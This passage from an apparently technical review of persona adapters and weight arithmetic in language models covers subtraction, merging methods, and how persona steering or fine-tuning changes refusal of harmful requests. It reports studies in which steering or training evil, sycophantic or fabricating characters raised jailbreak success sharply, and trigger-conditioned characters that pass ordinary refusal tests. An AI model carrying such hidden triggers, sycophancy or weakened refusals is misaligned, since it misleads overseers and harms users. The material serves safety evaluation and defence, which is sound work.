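Subtracting the high-trait updates lowered the traits, as hoped. Extraversion fell from 2.80 to 1.35, below the 1.95 of the model fine-tuned for low extraversion.

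In Sun and colleagues' results, subtracting a low-trait update left all five scores (last row) below the unmodified model's, by between 0.05 (extraversion) and 0.82 (neuroticism), although they write that it increased the score. The scores are higher only than those in the row above. So the updates carry some information about direction, but subtraction did not produce a high trait in any of the five cases.

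Neuroticism fell along with the four more welcome traits, so the model seems to have had less personality of any kind, rather than just a less pleasant one. Some of its answers included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", although the prompt had told it to imagine being a real person. The judge's scale starts at "not at all" for each trait, so a disclaimer would presumably score low on all five. According to Sun and colleagues, the problem arises because subtraction removes not only the trait but also conversational structure and emotional expression that all ten updates share.

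### A shared part and a trait part

A simple model makes this explanation precise. Let c be what every persona update has in common, and t the trait:

high = c + t

low = c − t

Subtracting the low-trait update gives t − c, which adds the trait t but removes the shared part c. Half the difference between the high-trait and low-trait updates isolates the trait, since (high − low)/2 = t, and half their sum isolates c.

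The same calculation can be done roughly with the questionnaire scores. The drop from the starting score to the average of the two subtraction scores estimates the effect of losing c, and half the gap between the two subtraction scores estimates the effect of t. For extraversion, the starting score is 2.80 and the average is 2.05, so losing c lowers the score by 0.75 points, and t shifts it by 0.70 in either direction. Subtracting the low-trait update therefore gives 2.80 − 0.75 + 0.70 = 2.75. For openness, losing c lowers the score by 1.38, and t shifts it by only 0.58.

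The scores also show a weakness in the linear model. If effects were linear, subtracting the updates would separate the two ends of a trait as far as adding them does. With addition, half the gap between the ends was 1.27 for extraversion, nearly twice the figure for subtraction, and 1.44 for conscientiousness, compared with 0.23 for subtraction. A language model that keeps pointing out that it is an AI may have less room to display a trait.

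The cosine similarity between the high and low updates indicates how large the shared part is. If c and t are at right angles, then

cos(high, low) = (|c|² − |t|²) / (|c|² + |t|²)

and therefore

|t|² / |c|² = (1 − cos) / (1 + cos)

With a cosine of 0.3, the squared norm of t is 0.7/1.3 = 0.54 times that of c, so the shared part makes up 65% of each update's squared norm. Sun and colleagues found cosines above 0.3, so the trait's share is even smaller in their case. With a cosine of −0.3, the ratio is 1.3/0.7 = 1.86 and the shared part makes up 35%.

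### Testing the model on many adapters

Real adapters for opposite adjectives, such as "bold" and "timid", are never exact opposites, because each contains a part specific to its adjective. If these parts are unrelated, the average cosine between adapters from the same end of a trait is c's share of the squared norm plus t's share. For adapters from opposite ends, the average is c's share minus t's.

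The follow-up project's 134 adapters fit this well. After preference training, their average cosines were +0.245 and −0.081 before rounding, which imply 8.2% for c and 16.3% for t. *Personality in weight space*, the project's companion site, reports that the measured share along the average of all 134 adapters was 7.9%. After the second stage, fine-tuning on the model's own transcripts, the average cosines were +0.191 and +0.123. These imply 15.7% for c, against a measured 15.1%, and 3.4% for t. Some agreement is expected because both estimates come from the same weights, but they would disagree if each of the five traits had its own separate shared part.

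The trait part of the update therefore had about twice the squared norm of the shared part when training used contrasting pairs, and about a fifth of it when training used imitation. This is consistent with the idea that Sun and colleagues' updates were hard to reverse because their training was purely imitative.

An earlier experiment from the same project, *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, is a better test because it removed the shared part, c. A teacher wrote 256 preference pairs per adjective, producing both ends of the trait together. Before c was removed, the average cosines were +0.450 and −0.209, so c should hold 12% of the squared norm and t 33%. With c removed, the model predicts cosines of +0.375 and −0.375, and the measured values were +0.375 and −0.343.

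The project also subtracted the second stage's shared direction from the unmodified model. Subtracting about five times the amount found in a finished persona cut first-person words from 36 to 22 per thousand and raised second-person words from 23 to 34. The model spoke less as a person and gave the user more advice, a milder form of saying "As an AI, I do not have feelings". A mixture of the same 134 adapters, half added and half subtracted, did not have this effect at the same norm. In that mixture, the shared part had almost entirely cancelled, entry by entry.

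Most of this direction comes from the recipe. Five adapters trained with a constitution describing no distinctive personality had a cosine of 0.30 with the direction, compared with 0.39 for the trait adapters.

### Removing only the unwanted part

Under this model, subtraction should work better if we find c, leave it alone and subtract only the rest. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. They trained one adapter on ordinary instructions and answers and another on false answers. For each pair of corresponding rows in the two update matrices, they scaled the rows to the same length and took the direction of their sum as the shared part. They removed this part from the false-answer row and subtracted only what remained.

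Write the ordinary update as c + t and the false-answer update as c − t. At strength λ, the two kinds of subtraction give

plain subtraction: (1 − λ)c + (1 + λ)t

extraction first: c + (1 + λ)t

Both methods strengthen truthfulness equally, but plain subtraction removes 60% of c at λ = 0.6 and all of it at λ = 1. LLaMA-7B is a raw text predictor, so c includes much of its ability to answer questions at all.

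The results match this closely. Plain subtraction made the text repetitive at strengths above 0.6 and useless at 1. Asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, the model at 0.6 chose the tortoise, then kept repeating itself about its shell. With extraction first, the text stayed normal even at a strength of 2. The gains in truthfulness were small. The share of truthful answers rose from 31.3% to 32.3% with the best plain subtraction and to 34.6% with the best extraction. The difference was larger for toxicity, where toxic replies fell from 12.5% to 10.0% with plain subtraction and to 6.0% with extraction.

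A single shared direction may be too simple for a large collection of updates. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) looks instead for a shared set of directions, or subspace. The method projects directions repeatedly onto the outputs that each update can change, keeping those that barely change. Subtracting only what is left of a toxic update after removing the shared part reduced toxicity by 47% on the ToxiGen benchmark and preserved general knowledge, whereas subtracting the whole update lowered scores on knowledge and reasoning.

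However, what counts as shared depends on which updates are in the pool. Personas might share a chatty tone, and adding a safety update could leave a much smaller common part. The "unique" part of every persona would then change, even without retraining.

A developer who can train both ends of a trait doesn't need to search for c, because subtracting one update from the other cancels it. *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this for writing style, adding the difference in weights between models trained on contrasting styles at a chosen strength. For a pair of persona updates with a cosine of 0.3, half the difference has 59% of the norm of either update but the same amount of trait.

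### Adapters that reverse well

In *Persona Cartography*, the raising and lowering adapters in each pair have a negative cosine with each other. The formula above then implies that the trait outweighs the shared part, so a negative coefficient should work better than it did for Sun and colleagues.

Inverting an adapter reversed its effect, at least for neuroticism. On the impossible puzzles, the inverted raising adapter calmed Gemma-3-27B about as much as the lowering adapter did, and the inverted lowering adapter made it more frustrated, much as the raising adapter did. If the raising adapter is modelled as c + t and the lowering adapter as c − t, the inverted raising adapter differs from the lowering adapter by 2c. Their similar behaviour suggests that c affects frustration less than t does. c might still strongly affect refusal, which a safety team could check by giving the same harmful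 requests to Gemma with each of these two adapters.

The team used principal component analysis to try to remove the bias its adapters shared, but the adapters lost their traits. This method finds the directions along which a set of points varies, ordered from most variation to least. For the ten adapters and the unmodified model, it gave ten directions, and the team shifted the adapters along the last one.

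The direction is weak evidence that the adapters have a shared part, because ten adapters with nothing in common would also produce it. If ten updates have equal norms and are all at right angles to each other, the direction of least variation points towards their average. All ten have exactly the same position along it, and only the unmodified model differs. The failure is therefore little evidence that a trait can't survive without a real shared part. Having nothing in common wouldn't explain why the traits vanished either, because subtracting the average of ten unrelated adapters should leave each one 90% of its squared norm.

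Subtraction can have side effects even when little of c is involved. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* steered Qwen3.5-4B along five directions that contrast opposite adjectives, so most of the shared part should cancel. Moving one adapter's worth along the competence direction raised judged conscientiousness by 0.7 points on a 1-to-7 scale, while moving equally far backwards lowered it by 3.5. Part of this asymmetry is a ceiling effect, since the unmodified model already scored 5.7. But moving backwards along any of the five directions, including warmth and arousal, lowered both conscientiousness and intellect. A negative coefficient may easily make a model less capable in general.

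### Subtracting several updates

The most thorough test of negative coefficients comes from robot control. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) took a model that could perform ten simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, and subtracted the update for one skill at a time. Of the ten subtractions at full strength, five suppressed the chosen skill and left a fair amount of the others, three failed to suppress it, and two disabled every skill.

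They then chose the best coefficient for each of the five successes and tested it from new starting positions. The unwanted skill failed all 20 trials in every case. The other nine skills kept 52% of their earlier success rate on average, ranging from 78% for one subtraction to 4% for another, and four of the five subtractions completely disabled at least one of them. A developer who tested only the unwanted skill would have missed this damage.

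Subtracting two or more skills at once was much worse, even though the researchers reduced the coefficient to 1/√k for k skills to keep the total change about the same size. When they subtracted two skills, the remaining skills fell to 10%, and when they subtracted three or more, the robot could do nothing.

The shared-part model offers an explanation. If every update contains c, subtracting k of them at 1/√k removes √k times c, or 1.41c for two and 1.73c for three. These amounts are close to the 1.5c removed by subtracting any single update at 1.5, which also disabled every skill. But the model can't be the whole explanation. The robot still failed at full strength when the researchers made two updates orthogonal before subtracting them, so that any common direction was subtracted only once.

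Subtraction also seemed to hide a skill more than erase it, since retraining brought it back quickly. If unwanted character traits behave the same way, ordinary fine-tuning could later restore one that a developer thought was gone.

### When a persona and a safety update share a part

The same arithmetic applies to a persona and a safety update that have something in common:

persona = c + p

safety = c + s

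Suppose the persona update is c + p and the safety update is c + s, where c is the part they share. Adding the updates gives 2c + p + s, which doubles the shared part. Subtracting the persona update from the safety update gives s − p, which removes the shared part entirely. Subtracting the persona update at half strength leaves half of c. If c, p and s are at right angles and equally large, the two updates have a cosine of 0.5, and c accounts for half of each update's squared norm and 67% of the sum's.

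How much this matters depends on what c does. Doubling c might make the assistant wordy if c is only a conversational manner, but it could cause over-refusal if c includes caution, perhaps because the same teacher model wrote both sets of training answers. Subtraction is riskier. A developer who subtracts a neuroticism adapter from a safe assistant to make it calmer might also remove part of what the safety training had added, and a test of calmness wouldn't reveal the loss.

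A contrastive persona avoids this particular problem:

base + safety + a · (high − low)/2

The difference between the high and low adapters excludes whatever they share, so applying the persona neither doubles nor removes the shared part, whether a is positive or negative. This method requires a second adapter for every trait.

Subtracting one control adapter from every persona would take less work, but the follow-up project's figures are discouraging. A control adapter has a cosine of 0.30 to the shared direction, so only about 9% of its squared norm lies along that direction. Subtracting the adapter would also subtract the component that makes up the other 91% from each persona.

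The contrast can't remove an overlap between the trait and the safety update. If high agreeableness makes a model refuse more and low agreeableness makes it refuse less, that effect is part of t and stays in the difference at full strength.

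## What a change of character does to refusal

Lowering a model's agreeableness seems to weaken its refusals. *Persona Cartography* tested its trait adapters for safety on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant that already refuses most harmful requests. The adapter for lowering agreeableness made the model comply more often with harmful requests from the CoCoNot benchmark.

The result could have been the opposite, because the constitution's definition of agreeableness includes trust and compliance as well as altruism. A more compliant assistant might carry out more harmful requests, while a more altruistic one would decline them. Altruism seems to have the stronger effect in this model.

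The adapter had this effect with no separate safety update present, so a developer needs to measure it before any merge.

### Refusing more or judging better

Persona Cartography also measured harmful compliance and over-refusal on WildJailbreak, which contains both harmless requests and jailbreaks (harmful requests written to get past a model's safety training). Raising agreeableness reduced harmful compliance, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Raising conscientiousness changed harmful compliance slightly and over-refusal hardly at all. Raising both traits together reduced harmful compliance while keeping over-refusal low, which no single adapter did.

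A model can refuse more harmful requests because it refuses everything more readily, or because it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Log-odds give a simple way to distinguish the two:

separation = log-odds(refusing a harmful request) − log-odds(refusing a harmless request)

Suppose a model refuses 88.1% of harmful requests and 11.9% of harmless ones. The log-odds of refusal are 2 and −2, a separation of 4. If a persona adds 1 to both, the model refuses 95.3% of harmful requests and 26.9% of harmless ones. It refuses more often, but the separation is still 4, so it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

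The agreeableness result could be mostly a shift of this kind. Adding conscientiousness seems to bring a real improvement. Conscientiousness alone hardly changed the refusal of harmless requests, so if the effects simply added, the two adapters together would over-refuse about as much as agreeableness alone, but they over-refused less. Perhaps the adapters interact, in this case usefully. The team also scaled the adapters in the combination, so the weaker agreeableness adapter may explain part of the improvement. Testing agreeableness alone at the same coefficient would show whether it does.

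### Is refusal part of the character?

One reading of these results is that refusal is part of the assistant's character. On this reading, the model declines to help with a theft because it is producing the words of a decent assistant, and it declines less often when the character is nastier. The other reading is that refusal is a separate behaviour, learned in safety training, which almost any further change to the model can disturb.

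Keeping the assistant's default character in place evidently protects some refusals, which gives the first reading some support. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps characters and 240 traits in a model's activations. It also introduces activation capping, which keeps the model's activations from drifting too far from those of its usual assistant character. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) say capping roughly halves the success of persona-based attacks, though many still succeed.

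A developer with adapters for both ends of a trait can estimate how much each reading explains, using the same arithmetic as for subtraction. Let m be the attack success rate, or its log-odds:

trait part = [m(high) − m(low)] / 2

common part = [m(high) + m(low)] / 2 − m(base)

If refusal is part of the character, training toward opposite ends of a trait should move refusal in opposite directions, and the trait part of the change should be large. If character training only disrupts refusal, training toward either end should damage it, and the common part should be large.

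### The same character by prompt and by steering

The largest set of figures for this calculation comes from prompting and activation steering rather than adapters. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) defined 25 personas and tested each on about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, including medicine, fraud and cybersecurity. Ten personas raise or lower a single Big Five trait, ten combine traits, four represent narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and a mixture of these, and one is neutral. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, judged the answers.

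The prompted version of a persona is a description of about 50 words in the system prompt. For the steered version, Li and colleagues took 200 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence high in a trait and one low in it, and averaged the difference in activations to get a direction for the trait. They scaled this direction to length 1 and added it at eight of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. For a persona with several traits they added several directions, and for a low trait they reversed the sign.

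The persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness had an attack success rate of 3.8% when prompted and 81.8% when steered, so a team that tested only prompts would have picked it as one of the safest. The rate for the persona low in conscientiousness fell from 41.4% when prompted to 29.5% when steered.

One possible explanation is that steering was simply stronger than prompting. To check, Li and colleagues had another model rate the traits in answers to 50 everyday prompts, on a scale from −2 to 2. They then chose the steering coefficient that best matched the prompted versions of three personas on average. The best match was 1.0, the value they had already used, with an average gap of 0.22. The match was worse for the conscientious and agreeable persona, whose gap was 0.41 at 1.0 and 0.33 at 0.75. The strengths were therefore only roughly matched for this persona, which had the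 most striking result.

A test at lower steering strength is more convincing. With the coefficient at 0.25, five steered personas had an average attack success rate of only 11.3%, yet their ranking by danger was almost the reverse of their ranking under prompting (a correlation of −0.90). Five personas is a small sample, but excessive steering can't easily explain the reversal, because it was clearest at the lowest strength.

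Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Arditi and colleagues had found a direction in the activations that controls refusal, and steering towards a trait can also move the model along or against that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, conscientiousness had an average cosine similarity of −0.16 with the refusal direction, agreeableness −0.11, openness −0.09, extraversion −0.03 and neuroticism +0.08. Adding conscientiousness and agreeableness therefore pushes the model away from refusal, even though these traits suggest a responsible and considerate person. The overlap is small, however. Even for conscientiousness, less than 3% of the trait direction's squared length lies along the refusal direction.

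### How much damage steering does by itself

The attack success rates for single traits on Llama-3.1-8B show that this explanation leaves out a lot. With the neutral persona, attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time when the persona was prompted and 3.8% of the time in the steering test.

| Trait | High, prompted | Low, prompted | High, steered | Low, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 10.5% | 10.8% | 81.0% | 40.7% |
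| Conscientiousness | 5.4% | 41.4% | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | 5.6% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | 2.7% | 11.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | 31.3% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 62.5% |

For four of the five traits, the steered version that points away from refusal is the more dangerous one, as the explanation predicts. The exception is extraversion, which has the smallest cosine. But none of the versions that point towards refusal is safer than the neutral persona, though the explanation implies they all should be. For example, attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time when Llama was steered towards low conscientiousness, which should have made it refuse more.

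The clearest comparison is between the conscientious, agreeable persona and the persona low in both traits. Their steering directions differ only in sign. The attack success rate was 81.8% for the first and 73.0% for the second. The trait part is half the difference, or 4.4 percentage points, and the common part is 73.6. In log-odds they are about 0.25 and 4.5, so the imbalance isn't caused by measuring in percentages.

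Most of the damage to this model therefore seems to come from steering along these directions at all, not from the character they represent. That would also explain why the 24 steered personas averaged 61.8%. Personas with several traits, whose combined steering is usually stronger, averaged 68.3%, compared with 52.8% for single traits. Adding a random direction of the same length would be a natural control, but Li and colleagues don't report one. Their neutral persona can't serve as that control because it has no high or low trait and so apparently adds no direction.

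One of the steered answers also suggests damage to the model more than a change of character. Asked about plagiarism, the model refused when a prompt gave it the conscientious and agreeable persona. When it was steered toward that persona, it began "Plagiarism is a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and went on to give advice, which a conscientious person would be unlikely to write. The answer is fluent, though, and Li and colleagues found that unsafe answers from this persona generally were, so garbled text doesn't explain the high rate of unsafe answers.

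Steering had far less effect on the other three models.

| Model | Neutral, prompted | Other personas, prompted | Other personas, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 3.5% |

Li and colleagues suggest that Gemma and the larger Qwen resist this kind of change. Alternatively, steering may have barely changed these models' characters. Li and colleagues matched the strength of steering to prompting only on Llama, and a steering vector of length 1 may be tiny relative to another model's activations. Gemma's steered personas all scored between 9.5% and 11.7%, as expected if steering did almost nothing.

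The experiments by Feng and colleagues are some evidence of real resistance. Their steering clearly changed the character of an older Qwen model but moved its attack success rate by only about 5 points either way. The Llama result is not unique. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons before answering, steering towards conscientiousness and agreeableness gave an attack success rate of 60.0% at a coefficient of 4, compared with 28.8% for the neutral persona.

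### What carries over to adapters

An adapter works differently from both methods. Unlike a steering vector, it makes changes that depend on the input, and it has been trained so that the model gives good in-character answers. There is no reason to expect the 81.8% to carry over to adapters.

*Persona Cartography* used the same Llama model, so at least the direction of the effect is comparable. Its adapters affected safety in the same direction as prompts. Raising agreeableness made the model safer and lowering it made the model less safe, whereas under steering the high-agreeableness version was the more dangerous one. This is only one trait, and the two projects used different harmful requests. Still, it makes sense that training on examples of agreeable answers would be more like asking for such answers than like adding a fixed vector.

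Prompting may therefore let developers screen characters with little compute before training any adapters. The ranking of prompted personas by danger was also similar across Li and colleagues' four models, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.96. Prompting can't reveal damage caused by training itself, so the developer also needs a control adapter and a refusal test on the model that will carry the persona.

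A trained persona may also last longer within a conversation than a prompted one. Persona Cartography lowered Llama's openness with a prompt and with an adapter, then tracked it over 15-turn conversations. Only the prompt's effect wore off. If an adapter weakens refusal, then, refusal probably won't recover as the conversation goes on.

### Characters trained on ordinary questions

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that safety depends on a trained character. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. They used ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, and GPT-5 wrote 6,000 answers for each character in each subject.

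They then tried 100 harmful instructions, framed to suit the character, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was of practical use. These are the attack success rates before and after training:

| Character | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% | 76% | 0% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 0% | 45% |
| Making things up | 0% | 72% | 0% | 81% |

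Su and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches a general disposition that governs behaviour in situations unlike the training data. In the evil Qwen model, successful attacks moved the activations along a direction associated with evil, while harmful requests that failed left them near their usual level. They also compared the evil character with training on wrong advice. Wrong advice lowered scores on general knowledge but produced almost no malicious answers, whereas the evil character did the reverse, so the evil model hadn't merely learned errors.

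The last row of the table is harder to explain by character. The character instructed to invent facts confidently was about as vulnerable as the evil one, though its instruction doesn't involve malice. One possible reason is that all three training sets consist of thousands of answered questions, and such training may weaken refusal whatever the character. Comparing each model with its own starting point can't separate this effect from the effect of character. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence from activations is correlational.

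In a variant of the experiment, Su and colleagues trained models to show the character only when a particular word or phrase appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests. With the trigger and a suitably framed request, attacks succeeded 44% to 95% of the time. These models would have passed an ordinary refusal test. A persona adapter has no hidden trigger, but its character may also show more in some conversations than in others, so the refusal test should include conversations that bring the character out.

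The role-play models that Zhao and colleagues trained fit both readings. Refusal fell on average across many presumably harmless roles, which suggests a general disturbance, but it fell more for villains, which suggests that the character also matters.

Most persona adapters in products will be much milder than an evil assistant, and warmth is a more typical aim. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes creating training data by rewriting existing answers. The instructions were to add empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend while keeping every fact the same. The resulting models were still less reliable and more sycophantic. Neither effect is a failure to refuse, but both appeared even though the instructions were meant to change only the tone.

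Warmth is close to agreeableness, and the adapter for raising agreeableness also made Llama apologise more often for correct answers. The same persona can therefore refuse more harmful requests and also give in more easily to a mistaken user. A developer who measures only refusal would record a gain in safety and miss the second effect.

### Safety training that works through character

If character can weaken refusal, the right character might also strengthen it. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, using a Mistral-7B model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. That model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark.

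Each rank-64 adapter gave this model one of four ethical characters. The consequentialist judges actions by their results, the deontologist follows moral rules, the virtuous character aims at excellence and integrity, and the subordinate one defers to human authority. For each character, a larger model criticised and rewrote answers to harmful requests according to that character's constitution. Each adapter was trained on 500 of these rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. For some adapters the rewritten answers covered many kinds of harm, and for others they covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The table gives the share of harmful answers after training.

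| Character | Many kinds of harm | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

The effects of the narrow training extended well beyond its subject. Del Pinal and colleagues removed anything about chemical and biological harm from the harassment examples, yet the rate of harmful answers in that category fell from 97.6% to between 31.9% and 44.3%. Training on harassment alone also gave the adapters the intended outlook. The deontological model endorsed 96% of deontological positions and 35% of utilitarian ones, while the consequentialist model endorsed 32% of deontological positions and 84% of utilitarian ones.

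It is less clear that the outlook caused the refusals to spread. Every safety example taught the model both to refuse a harmful request and to reason in a certain way, and 500 plain refusals with no ethical outlook might have spread just as far. When the examples covered many kinds of harm, three very different moral outlooks scored within 4 points of each other, so the choice of outlook seems to matter little as long as it favours refusing. The subordinate character did worst in all three columns, which is a warning for anyone who wants an especially obedient persona. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so these figures don't measure over-refusal.

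Merzouk and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving harmful requests out of the training. They trained a rank-64 adapter on just 66 negative statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and taught the model to answer that it disagreed. The statements concern agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Before each round of updates, an optimiser searched for a limited change to the model's activations that made the model more likely to agree. The adapter then learned to disagree despite that change.

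After 30 steps of this training, Qwen3-8B had an attack success rate near zero on HarmBench for both direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak. The training prompt had told the model that it could decline to answer, which might have taught it to refuse. Merzouk and colleagues removed that sentence and retrained, and the attack success rate on direct requests was still only 4%.

Training on personality statements raised over-refusal from 53% to 66% on a set of harmless requests chosen because they look harmful. Conventional adversarial training on thousands of harmful prompts raised it to 99%. In log-odds, the personality training added about 0.5 to the refusal of harmless requests and the conventional training about 4.5. Since the two models resist attacks about equally well, the one trained on personality statements separates harmful from harmless requests much better.

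A further test complicates this apparently good evidence that refusal belongs to the character. Merzouk and colleagues also trained the model to give the opposite answers, agreeing with the unpleasant statements and disagreeing with the pleasant ones. If a considerate character produced the refusals, this version should have become more dangerous, but its attack success rate also fell in the end, as it did with shuffled answers and with traits unrelated to safety. These versions lost much more general ability than the original. With attack success at 5%, the original scored at least 19% higher than the others on a short knowledge test.

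The adversarial training therefore seems to account for much of the fall in harmful answers, while the choice of statements determines how much ability the model keeps. The common part in the earlier formula is again large, but here it makes the model refuse more. A developer can't assume that the side effects of a training pipeline always weaken safety.

### What each reading predicts for a combined model

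The two readings lead to different expectations when a developer adds a persona to a safe model.

| Test | If refusal is part of the character | If refusal is a separate behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a trait, then lower it | Refusal moves in opposite directions | Refusal changes the same way both times |
| Add a control adapter | Refusal hardly changes | Refusal changes about as much as with a trait adapter |
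| Strengthen the safety update | Refusal returns and the persona weakens | Refusal returns and the persona stays |
| Remove the overlap between the two updates | Refusal returns only as the trait fades | Refusal may return while the trait stays |

The first two tests don't need a separate safety update, so a developer can run them before merging anything. The requests have to be hard enough that the refusal rate can rise or fall, since a model that already refuses 99% of them can barely improve.

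The character and the training pipeline probably both reduce refusals. Suppose an adapter for a cold, blunt character subtracts 1.5 from the log-odds of refusing a harmful request, and the control adapter subtracts 1.0. Roughly two-thirds of the reduction then comes from the pipeline. The developer might reverse that part by adding refusals to the persona's training data or changing the training recipe, without making the character warmer.

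The remaining 0.5 may be due to the character itself. A stronger safety update could compensate for it, but if that update increases refusal in general, the model will also refuse more harmless requests. The alternative is to write a narrower constitution, describing someone who is blunt in conversation but still cares what happens to other people. The steroid example from Maiya and colleagues suggests that a model's manner can change without changing what it refuses, when the constitution describes only a manner.

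## Merging a persona update with a safety update

A developer can merge a persona update with a separate safety update in four steps: check that both come from the same version of the base model, compare their norms, choose a merging method, and try a range of coefficients. No published study appears to have merged separately trained persona and safety adapters and then measured both the character and the refusals. The evidence comes from merging safety updates with other kinds of updates, such as those for medical knowledge or harm classification, or an adapter that makes the model obedient.

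### Checking the base version

Adding an update to the wrong base model can do damage, even if that model is closely related to the right one. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) found two faulty adapters among the public ones they gathered for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One, listed as a coding specialist, had a norm of 0.02 and did almost nothing. The other was described on its web page as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file listed Llama 3 as its base.

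These two faulty adapters made interference look much worse than it was. Merging four sound adapters lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 9.2 points, while merging two sound adapters with the two faulty ones lowered it by 21.7 points. Aharon and colleagues estimate that the faulty adapters inflated the drop by about 10 points, and nearly all of that came from the Llama 3 adapter. Adding it to the four sound adapters lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 38.1%, while adding the other, near-empty one lowered it only to 61.2%.

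The Llama 3 adapter also had a norm of 46, nearly three times that of the largest sound adapter, so its size may have caused part of the damage. Testing the adapter on Llama 3 would distinguish between the two explanations.

The developer can, in seconds, compare the base named in the configuration file with the model in use and reject any adapter whose norm is close to zero. Looking at a few outputs is no substitute for these two checks, because on ten short prompts the Llama 3 adapter changed the model's next-word predictions less than the sound maths adapter did. Mismatches are common. Of 80 public adapters that Aharon and colleagues sampled for two models, only 6 passed both checks, though many of the others probably work well on the version they were made for. One role-play adapter they considered for version 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct was made for version 0.2, though its norm looked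 normal.

The developer also has to settle whether the base is the raw text predictor or the finished assistant. Suppose the safety update is the assistant minus the raw model, and the persona adapter comes from training the assistant. Then

raw + (assistant − raw) + (persona model − assistant) = persona model

and the supposed merge only rebuilds the assistant with its persona attached. A real merge needs either a persona trained from the raw model or a safety adapter trained from the assistant.

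### Comparing the norms

The norms of the four sound adapters ranged from 1.1 for the general language adapter to 16.6 for the maths adapter. At equal coefficients, the maths adapter therefore changed the weights more than 15 times as much as the general language adapter.

Computing a norm doesn't require multiplying out the thin matrices. For each layer, the squared norm of BA is the sum of the diagonal entries of BᵀB · AAᵀ, an r × r matrix. Multiplying each layer's squared norm by the square of its LoRA constant, summing over all layers, and taking the square root gives the total norm.

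Matching norms automatically would be a mistake, because a norm also reflects the learning rate and the amount of training. If a safety update is four times as large as a persona update, multiplying the persona update by four applies it at four times its trained strength, which could harm the model's general ability. Shrinking the safety update to a quarter would avoid that, but could make the model lose most of its refusals.

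### Four merging methods

Linear averaging takes a weighted average of two complete models. *SimMerge* (2026) defines it as

merged = (1 − t) · model₁ + t · model₂

with t between 0 and 1. If both models share a base, this equals base + (1 − t) · update₁ + t · update₂. An even average therefore runs both updates at half strength, which is a different model from one with both at full strength.

SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. *Querit-Reranker* (2026) gives the formula

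merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] · model₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] · model₂

where Ω is the angle between the models' weights. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), which describes a widely used merging toolkit, credits SLERP's success to the arc often having a lower loss than the straight line. But two models fine-tuned from one base are usually almost parallel, which leaves hardly any arc to follow. At an angle of 2 degrees, an even SLERP multiplies each model by 0.50008 instead of 0.5.

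SLERP differs more from plain averaging when it is applied to the updates alone than to complete models, because the angle between the updates can be large. At t = 0.5, the result has the same direction as the plain average but a larger norm. Some versions, including the one in *SimMerge*, first scale both inputs to norm 1. This scaling barely matters for complete models, whose norms are nearly equal, but it gives a small persona update the same weight as a large safety update.

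TIES-Merging first trims each update, keeping the largest entries (20% by default) and setting the rest to zero. Yadav and colleagues found that keeping the top 20% of an update's entries worked about as well as keeping all of them. For each position, the method then adds up the remaining entries and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the nonzero entries with that sign, multiplies the result by a coefficient and adds it to the base.

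DARE sets each entry of an update to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p. The average value of an entry stays the same, since

(1 − p) · x/(1 − p) + p · 0 = x

and a layer's expected output therefore stays the same too. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, removed 90% of the entries of several fine-tuning updates with little loss. Dropping 30% or 40% without enlarging the survivors did noticeable harm. The method also failed after continued pre-training, which had moved weights by around 0.03, compared with less than 0.002 for ordinary fine-tuning.

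DARE preserves each update's average but adds noise. The expected squared norm grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the drop rate, or tenfold at p = 0.9. If both updates use the same p, they grow by the same factor, so DARE doesn't correct an imbalance in their sizes.

An example with three weights shows how the methods differ. The persona update is (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) and the safety update is (1.0, 0.8, −0.9). The safety update's norm is 1.565, which is 4.18 times the persona update's norm of 0.374.

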